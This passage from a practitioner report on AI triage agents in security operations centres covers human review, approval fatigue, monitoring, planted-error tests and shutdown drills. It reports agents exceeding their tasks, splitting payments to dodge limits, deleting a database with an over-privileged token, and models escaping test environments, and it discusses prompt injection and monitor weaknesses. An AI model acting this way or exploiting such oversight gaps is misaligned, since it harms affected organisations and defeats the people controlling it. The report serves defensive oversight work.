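| Analysts judge all 25 and see the verdicts | 19% | 16% |
| Analysts judge all 25 without an agent | 18% | 36% |
| Analysts see "malicious" verdicts and judge the other 20 emails without a verdict | 13% | 36% |

Even the weak check would have cut missed attacks from 30% to 19%. Analysts would have had to read about 37 extra emails for each additional attack they caught. Hiding the verdict would have lowered that to about 24, but analysts would have called more than twice as many harmless emails malicious. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much a successful phishing email costs the company.

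The 46% figure comes from one planted email per analyst, with an explanation chosen to sound plausible. The analysts also had good reason to trust the verdicts, which they knew were right 95% of the time, and they earned more by working fast. The figure may therefore differ in a real SOC, but the gap between 46% and 17% is too large to be due to chance.

Microsoft has since released a preview that extends the agent to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. The agent also closes these alerts if it classifies them as false alarms. The trial covered only phishing emails, so customers need their own evidence before they let the agent close other alerts.

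### Why more review can lower detection

Adding reviewers can even make a SOC miss more attacks, according to a mathematical model by Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. In their example, detection software flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the flagged events, chosen at random. They confirm 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events. The system acts on every flagged event that nobody reviews. The shares of attacks and of harmless events that lead to action are then

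attacks: 0.984 × [0.9r + (1 − r)]

harmless events: 0.143 × [0.05r + (1 − r)]

When analysts review all flagged events instead of 12% of them, the share of harmless events the system acts on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks it acts on also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Reviewers see only events that the software has already flagged, so they can only cancel responses, and they cancel 10% of the correct ones. Similarly, in Microsoft's trial, the aware group rejected 12% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged.

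Attacks make up 2% of events in the example. Out of 10,000 events, full review would therefore miss about 17 more attacks but prevent about 1,170 wrongful actions. Full review is worthwhile unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a wrongful action. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, that threshold would be about $34,000 per missed attack.

The model favours automation because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that automatic responses always work. They acknowledge that more review becomes worthwhile if some responses fail, and that reviewing the most suspicious events first would generally give better results. On the other hand, the assumption that analysts recognise 90% of attacks may be too generous. If they recognised only 79%, as the control group did in Microsoft's trial, full review would lower detection to 0.78.

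Review of closed alerts has the opposite effect, because there a reviewer can only add detections. If the agent misses a share m of attacks, and people recheck a share r of its closed alerts and recognise a share d of the attacks among them, the share still missed is

m × (1 − r × d).

If an agent misses 20% of attacks, rechecking every closed alert would reduce the miss rate to 9.2% if reviewers did as well as the aware group (d = 54%), and to 3.4% if they did as well as the control group (d = 83%). Rechecking only 5% of closed alerts would leave the miss rate above 19%. Reviewing flagged alerts therefore mainly prevents wrongful actions, and a company that wants to catch more attacks has to have reviewers check closed alerts too.

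### How often people approve without checking

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue, the problem behind NIST's warning about constant requests, comes from outside SOCs. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most permission requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

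Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a separate model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

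Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. An automatic check may also share the agent's blind spots, a risk that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) identifies in AI monitors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In another experiment, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let about 40% of these through.

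Many approval requests leave out the facts a reviewer would need to refuse them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that damaged files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to review 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices.

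| The screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

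Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Reviewers found both much more demanding than the short description. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In a SOC, a request to isolate one laptop may look routine. The screen should also show the analyst if it is, for example, the third request in ten minutes to isolate a laptop belonging to the incident response team.

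### What a displayed confidence score does

Many products display the agent's confidence next to its verdict. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared this with other displays by having 12 analysts and 12 students each triage 16 simulated alerts. Participants were right 65% of the time with only a confidence bar, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% with a display of which facts would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional explanation. They changed their first judgement in 12% of cases with the bar alone and 23% with the bar and optional explanation.

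Every participant saw some form of AI advice, so the test can't show whether a confidence bar is worse than no advice. The test was also small, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Some novices accepted the written explanations uncritically. This fits a warning from two of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed, who said a model can give plausible reasons or sources for a wrong answer.

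A score can also do harm if analysts apply the wrong threshold to it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated analysts who escalate an alert only if the software gives at least a 70% probability of an attack. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490 with one detection model and barely changed the number with another. No real analysts took part, and the 70% threshold is an assumption about how they behave.

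They then assumed that a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. By the same reasoning as for isolating a laptop, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. With corrected probabilities and a rule to escalate uncertain cases, misses fell to 2,286 for the first model and 77 for the second, while false alarms rose by 57% and 50%. A screen that shows "12% chance of an attack, escalate above 9%" is safer than one that shows only "12%", which most people would read as a reason to close the alert. The percentage has to come from the agent's measured record, not its stated confidence.

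### Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has judged

When rechecking a closed alert, the reviewer should look at the alert and the logs and record a judgement before seeing the agent's verdict. If the two disagree, a second analyst decides. The main evidence is the gap between 46% and 17% in Microsoft's trial. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance.

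Hiding the agent's verdict doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures to make people think for themselves failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, not a significant difference. Those who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Hiding the verdict is most useful when the purpose is to find the agent's mistakes.

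Hiding the agent's verdicts creates extra work and more false alarms. Analysts may also dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating. A company can limit these problems by hiding verdicts only for a random sample of alerts and for alerts about its most important systems. "Malicious" verdicts did no measurable harm in Microsoft's trial, so analysts can see those at once when speed matters. The recheck queue should still include a few alerts the agent escalated, or analysts will know that a hidden verdict always means "harmless".

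### Requiring stronger proof for closing

An agent or analyst who wants to close an alert should have to name the record that rules out an attack, such as a maintenance ticket confirmed by its owner. Escalating should require only a suspicion. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also wanted models to err towards false alarms.

AIDA, the agent by Tsegai and colleagues, works roughly this way, which may partly explain its low miss rate. Four of its seven misses came from the ten attack investigations in which at least one search found nothing. Sending every investigation with an empty search to a person could overload analysts, because AIDA averaged 1.17 empty searches per investigation, nearly all of them on harmless alerts. Companies could instead list the two or three searches that must succeed for each type of alert, such as the account's recent logins for a password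 alert, and escalate only if one of those fails.

Requiring stronger proof increases the investigation load. The company should use past alerts to measure the increase before it introduces the rule, because overloaded analysts will start to miss attacks themselves.

### Limiting approvals per hour

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that companies should limit how many requests one person handles, but no study has established the right number. A company can base a first estimate on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes five minutes, 12 requests fill an hour, so six an hour would be a reasonable limit for an analyst who also has other work.

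Further requests should go to a colleague or wait. The software must never approve them automatically, or an attacker could set off a flood of harmless requests to get a dangerous one through. In the earlier laptop example, a ten-minute wait during a real attack would cost about $3,300, so the company needs a second reviewer on call for busy periods.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself. Some of Yan's participants could set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They got an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the agent's overreaching actions still went through, most of them after the participant had approved them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated fatigued users and found that fewer requests help only if dangerous actions still trigger one. In its tests, an agent could also avoid a payment limit by splitting the payment,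 unless there was a limit on the total. For a security agent, the hourly cap on isolations limits the total in the same way.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as Bono and Anthropic did, since it can't tell from its approval rate. Testers mislabel a real or staged attack as "harmless", add a plausible explanation, and put it in the recheck queue. They can also add requests for actions that no reviewer should approve. The policy service blocks these actions even if a reviewer approves them.

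*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which covers how AI developers oversee their own agents, recommends measuring how reliably the whole chain, including the human reviewers, catches problems. A SOC can estimate d in the formula for missed attacks by planting errors among the cases reviewers recheck. Planting two errors a day among 40 rechecks gives about 40 planted errors in a month. If reviewers catch 30 of them, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 87%. That is precise enough to judge a team but not an individual analyst.

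At 20 minutes per alert, two planted errors a day take up 40 minutes of analysts' time, plus the time to prepare them. Analysts should know that the queue contains planted errors and learn afterwards which ones they missed. Testers should also track false escalations, because an analyst who is afraid of missing a planted error can catch them all by escalating everything.

The company should set a minimum catch rate for reviewers in advance. If they fall below it, the company should check their workload first, because reminding tired people to be careful won't improve their performance. Until the rate recovers, the agent should no longer be allowed to close any type of alert where the company relied on those reviewers to catch the agent's mistakes.

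## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and recovering from its mistakes

An agent can get worse even after it has passed its tests and gone through every release stage. The vendor may replace the model, a firewall may stop sending logs, or the company may start using a cloud service that the tests never covered. Reviewers see only some of the agent's cases, so the company also needs a record of every case, regular checks on the agent's overall performance, and a rehearsed way to stop the agent and repair any damage.

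### What to record for every case

The record should let someone who wasn't there work out, a year later, what the agent knew and what it did.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The alert and all other text the agent received, unchanged | Whether an attacker planted text in it |
| Every search, with the system, the time period and the exact query | Whether the agent looked in the right place |
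| The result of every search, including empty, failed and shortened ones | Whether "nothing found" was true |
| The verdict, the stated confidence and the evidence cited | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
| Every action requested, the policy service's answer and any approver | What to undo, and who agreed to it |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | Which other cases a faulty version handled |
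| The identity and token used | Whether the agent or a person acted |

Suppose the agent closed the alert about daryl's password, and three weeks later an analyst found an intruder on the same server. The agent had written that there were no suspicious web requests. The search record shows that its query of the web log timed out and that the software gave the model an empty list. The agent could have written the same sentence after a search that worked and found nothing, so the analyst could not have found the fault from its explanation alone. The company can also use the search record to find every other case in which the query timed out.

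A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its verdict, just as its stated confidence may not be accurate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says in its account of the Five Eyes guidance on agents that such systems can obscure what caused an action, which makes accountability hard to trace. An attacker can also distort the explanation by planting text, as happened with the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test. The company should still keep the explanation, because it shows what an analyst read before agreeing with the agent.

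The software around the model should record the agent's actions and store the record where the agent can't change it. The SIEM and the device management tool keep their own logs of what the agent's account did, and the company can compare those logs with the record every day. If the SIEM logged a search under the agent's identity at 3:12 a.m. and no case contains it, either the record is incomplete or someone else is using the agent's token.

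Case records are cheap to store, since 1,000 cases a day at 100 kilobytes each add up to less than 40 gigabytes a year. The records will contain employees' data and probably some passwords, so few people should be able to read them.

### Random rechecks and planted attacks

Suppose the agent closed 10,000 alerts last month, and people rechecked 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no attacks. By the 3/n rule, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the closed alerts, or about 100, came from attacks. This assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they recheck. If they recognise only 83%, as the control group in Microsoft's trial did, the limit rises to about 120.

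The result means even less for most SOCs. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, the 10,000 alerts would include only about ten attack alerts, even if the agent had closed every alert it received. A sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including any of the ten, so an agent that never recognises an attack would pass this check in about three months out of four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to recheck about 2,600 alerts, which would take almost 870 hours at 20 minutes each.

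Planted attacks don't have this problem, because the testers know where they are. An agent with a miss rate of 20% has an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten distinct attacks. Testers can stage the attacks on live systems, as during shadow running, or replay old logs with new times and names. Replays take less work, but the agent may look up the machine, find no other trace of an attack, and close the alert for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real attack. Someone outside the shift should know about each planted attack, so they can call off a report to the regulator or a containment that would affect customers.

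Planted attacks also show which part of the SOC failed. Suppose testers stage 20 attacks. Four leave no usable logs, three leave logs but raise no alert, the agent closes the alerts for two, and a reviewer dismisses one. The SOC has missed ten attacks, but the agent is responsible for only two of those misses, and replacing it would not fix the other eight.

A company can't use another organisation's results in place of its own. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, stages attacks on other organisations to test their defences. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports on two such exercises that ended very differently.

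Random rechecks are still worth doing, because testers only plant attacks they have thought of. A recheck can uncover a new kind of attack, or show that the agent has been closing a whole type of alert for a bad reason.

### Overruled verdicts, new alerts and missing logs

The overrule rate is the share of the agent's verdicts that analysts change. It is normally high for escalated alerts, because most of them are harmless. At the 7.6% precision calculated for AIDA, analysts would overrule 92% of escalations. Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. If analysts used to overrule 3% of the closures they rechecked and now overrule 0.5%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. The company can check which by planting errors in the recheck queue. A jump the day after a vendor's update is easier to interpret, because the update probably caused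 it.

The company should also track which types of alert arrive, because test results apply only to the types tested. Suppose an agent misses 3% of familiar attacks and 30% of attacks on a new cloud service. If attacks on that service grow from 1% to 20% of all attacks, the overall miss rate rises from 3.3% to 8.4%, although the agent hasn't changed. The policy service should therefore send every new type of alert to people until the company has tested the agent on it.

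Missing logs are especially dangerous if an agent treats an empty search as a sign of safety, as the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often did. If a firewall stops sending logs, such an agent will close more alerts, and the failure will look like a quiet period. The company can set an alarm for any source that sends less than half its normal volume. It can also send a harmless test record through each source every hour and check that the agent's account can find it. This check would also reveal if the account had lost permission to read the logs. While a source is down, the policy service should not let the agent close alerts that depend on it.

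### Attacks that come to light later

When a customer, the police or an IT technician finds an attack that the SOC missed, the company should find out whether the attack triggered an alert and, if so, who or what closed it and why.

These discoveries also give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If outsiders report ten attacks in a year and the SOC had already caught seven of them, its estimated miss rate is 30%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The estimate is also probably too high, because outsiders may never notice attacks that the SOC stops early.

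A threat may remain after a case is marked as resolved. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, of the machines live scans found to be infected, security software had already marked 51% as "mitigated". The percentage leaves out machines that really were clean, so it doesn't mean that half of all such marks are wrong. But it is a good reason to rescan a random sample of the machines that the agent or another tool has marked as clean.

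### Watching the company's other agents

The SOC also has to watch the agents that other departments use. Developers' coding agents run commands, read stored passwords, open network tunnels and download software, as an intruder might.

The best figures on these alerts come from Intezer, which sells a SOC agent and so benefits if companies worry about the workload. Fishbein's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) found that AI tools and agents triggered 0.43% of alerts from Intezer's customers, or about 73,000 of 16.9 million, according to The Hacker News' reprint of the article (2026). She classified 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise and 5.8% as security risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, came from real attacks.

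AI-related alerts rose by 685%, or almost eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein describes this in one place as growth in their share of all alerts and in another as growth in their number. If their number grew, new Intezer customers could account for part of the increase. She warns that a team that plans for today's volume will be short of staff within three months. But if 0.43% of alerts are AI-related, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day gets about four of them, and even eight times as many would be only 34. Intezer also classified the alerts itself, so an attack it failed to recognise would count as noise.

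The alerts also miss much of the risk. When an employee connects an outside AI app to their work account or pastes a confidential document into a chatbot, security software on the laptop rarely raises an alert. To find these cases, the SOC has to review the list of apps employees have connected and the company's records of data sent to AI services.

**Telling an agent from its user.** If an agent runs under an employee's account, the log shows the employee's name for both. An analyst can usually separate them as follows:

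1. Check the identity. If the company gives each agent its own identity, the log already has the answer.
2. Find out which program started the command. A command that a coding agent started has the agent's program above it in the chain of processes, while one that the employee typed has an ordinary command window. Intruders can rename their programs, so the analyst should check the program's digital signature too.
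3. Look for a matching entry in the agent's own session record, with the same command at the same time.
4. Ask the employee, by phone or in person, whether they gave the agent that task. An intruder with the employee's account could answer a chat message.

A command can be harmful even when a known agent ran it. The employee may have asked for it, the agent may have gone beyond its task, an attacker's text may have misled the agent, or an intruder may have started the agent from a stolen account. A rule that closes every alert from a coding agent would make it easy for intruders to avoid detection. A narrower rule is safer, such as one that closes alerts only if an approved agent worked inside its project folder on a developer's laptop. A person should review an alert about the same agent on an accountant's laptop.

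The SOC's own agent will also set off alerts when it searches many machines or isolates one. The agent should never judge alerts about itself, so the fixed policy has to send them to people.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In October, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), responded with voluntary advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

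The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", meaning companies that only use agents. In its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, such as an agent trying to use a decoy token. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If an agent isolates a server without permission, that is a control incident if it acted unprompted, but not if it followed instructions an attacker planted in a log. The press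 release uses a looser definition, actions "outside of the user's intent", which would include both. The SOC won't know in the first hour which of the two happened, so it should respond to both in the same way.

An agent that closes an alert about a real attack also makes a serious mistake, but it stays within its permissions. The practices therefore don't directly address this mistake, which is the most likely failure of a triage agent, and a company has to plan for it separately.

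The table lists the ten practices and how a company that only uses agents could apply them.

| Practice | What such a company can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit the agent's access and network connections, write down its task, and build a way to cut it off. Preventing copies of the model is up to whoever hosts it. |
| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Define how serious each kind of incident is, run drills, and publish an address where outsiders can report problems |
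| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch what the agent does on the company's systems. It can't see inside the vendor's servers. |
| 4. Validate and secure monitors | Attempt a forbidden action and check that an alarm follows |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep the case records, and require the vendor to keep its own |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Lower the agent's authority and revoke its credentials |
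| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Retest the limits, and get the vendor's explanation of the cause |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact anyone whose systems or data the agent reached |
| 9. Notify government | Report voluntarily where no law already requires it |
| 10. Share information publicly | Publish what happened. Only the vendor knows whether other customers had the same problem. |

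Two of the agencies' detailed recommendations matter especially for a SOC. The first is to expect that agents will often find and exploit wrong settings and vulnerabilities, as the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did when it found a token with far too much access. The second, according to Johnson, is not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that AI developers do this almost everywhere, because people can't read so much data. A SOC has the same problem. Buying a second agent to watch the first can help, but the policy service and the planted attacks should not depend on a model.

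The division of work between vendors and customers is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May workshop, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, offers a framework that covers the responsibilities of both providers and customers. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, recommends this framework to companies that want to update their response plans. He thinks not many have done so for AI incidents.

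### What about the people an agent harms?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Practice 8 does cover coordination with affected parties, and practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the advice is voluntary and meant for the organisations that run the agents, so a company that an agent has broken into depends on the operator to notice, keep the evidence and get in touch.

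Any company could be breached by a vendor's agent and should prepare for it. One item in a SANS self-check is whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should specify whom to call, what to request from the vendor and what the company owes its own customers. The most useful evidence to request would be the agent's full record of commands, since the company's own logs may show only part of what the agent did.

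If a company's agent harms someone outside the company, the company should immediately preserve its record of the agent's actions. It should tell the affected party which systems the agent reached, when, and under which identity, even before it understands the cause.

### A shutdown drill

Practising is the only way for a company to find out whether it could stop its agent. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a discussion exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, is a good starting point. In it, a support agent at a small software company starts to read and edit the records of customers unrelated to its ticket. It uses a credential that should have expired months ago, but nobody had added it to the list for regular replacement. The team has to act before it knows whether the agent is faulty, a customer has tricked the agent, or an outsider has stolen its credential.

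A discussion tests people's decisions but not whether the commands work, so a SOC should also carry out the steps, using test accounts and a few real laptops whose owners have agreed. Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, an analyst discovers that the agent has closed an alert about a planted attack and isolated four laptops that were clean. The vendor installed a new model six days ago, and the agent last caught a planted attack nine days ago.

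**Stopping the agent.** The shift leader lowers the agent's authority to read-only in the policy service, without asking a manager. The CISA guidance described in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) is about intrusions, but its call for authorization in advance also applies here. The team needs a second method, such as disabling the agent's account, that works if the policy service is down. It must also stop any playbook that acts on the agent's verdicts and cancel approved actions that haven't run yet. Before ending the agent's sessions, the team saves the session records.

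**Revoking credentials.** Short-lived tokens expire, but the agent uses a longer-lasting credential to get new ones. It may also have others from the pilot, the vendor's connection or an employee's account. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list every such identity, key and token before an incident. They should also decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking live systems. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reported that 64% of the valid ones it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). In the drill, a tester therefore tries each old credential after the team has revoked it.

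To reverse the agent's mistakes, the team lists everything it changed in the past nine days, because the fault may predate the new model. The team should not undo everything at once, since some of the isolated laptops may really be infected. An analyst checks each laptop before releasing it, starting with those whose isolation does the most harm. The tools for reversing an action have to work even if the agent has isolated the computer that someone would normally use to run them.

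**Reopening closed cases.** If the agent closed 800 alerts a day for nine days, the team has 7,200 to reconsider, and reading them all would take 2,400 hours at 20 minutes each. The team should start with cases that resemble the missed one, in this example those where a search failed or found nothing. It should then read cases about administrators and important servers, and cases that the agent closed only because of text an attacker could have written. The team can run the previous model version on the remaining alerts and read those where the verdicts differ. If 4% differ, that is at most 288 alerts and 96 hours of reading. Reading a random sample of the others would help show whether both versions made the same mistakes. The team can do all this only if it still has the logs from those nine days.

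The shift leader calls the agent's owner, the owners of the affected systems, the four employees and the vendor's emergency number. Someone also has to determine whether the incident starts a legal reporting deadline and whether the agent affected anyone outside the company. In the drill, the shift leader actually calls these people, but messages to regulators and customers are drafted but not sent.

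**Working without the agent.** The 18 analysts in the earlier staffing example could read only 432 of the 1,000 alerts a day, so they need a list, written in advance, of which types to read first. Fixed rules can set aside some common harmless alerts, and former analysts or an outside firm can read some of the rest. Without that help, the backlog grows by 568 alerts a day and reaches about 1,700 after three days. Even in normal times, two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts, according to a 2025 SANS survey cited in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026).

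The company should repeat the drill under worse conditions. The SANS self-check asks whether a company has practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week, and whether it could keep working if its model provider refused to process its files during an incident. For example, a model might refuse to examine a malicious program.

Afterwards, the agent returns to the release stages described earlier. Johnson reports that the October practices call for executives to learn about the risks first and be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. For a SOC agent, the head of security and the agent's owner could both sign off on the restart.

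### What a failed drill looks like

The company should set time limits before the drill, or the participants will be inclined to accept whatever time they took. The limits in the table are suggestions.

| Step | Pass | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The policy service refuses the agent's next request within one minute of the decision | The only person with the necessary permission is on holiday, or a playbook keeps closing alerts |
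| Revoke | All old credentials stop working within 30 minutes | A forgotten key from the pilot still opens the SIEM |
| Reverse | Each wrongly isolated laptop is back within 15 minutes of the analyst's check | Nobody on shift knows how to release one |
| Reopen | The team has a complete, ranked list of closed cases within two hours | The vendor's export goes back only seven days |
| Notify | The vendor and every system owner respond within one hour | The emergency number reaches a sales office |
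| Work manually | Analysts are reading the most serious alerts within one hour | They read alerts in order of arrival |

A team can stop the agent in 40 seconds and still fail the drill if it forgets to revoke one of the agent's keys. If a tester can then use that key to search the SIEM, anyone who had stolen it could do the same after a real shutdown. The drill also fails if the team meets every limit only because the engineer who installed the agent happened to be in the room. The company should then repeat the drill at night, without that engineer.

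Until the company passes a repeat of the drill, it should reduce the agent's authority to what staff can handle. If they couldn't release the laptops in time, the agent should need approval to isolate one. If they couldn't find the closed cases, the agent should stop closing alerts on its own, because the company has no way to correct wrongly closed alerts.
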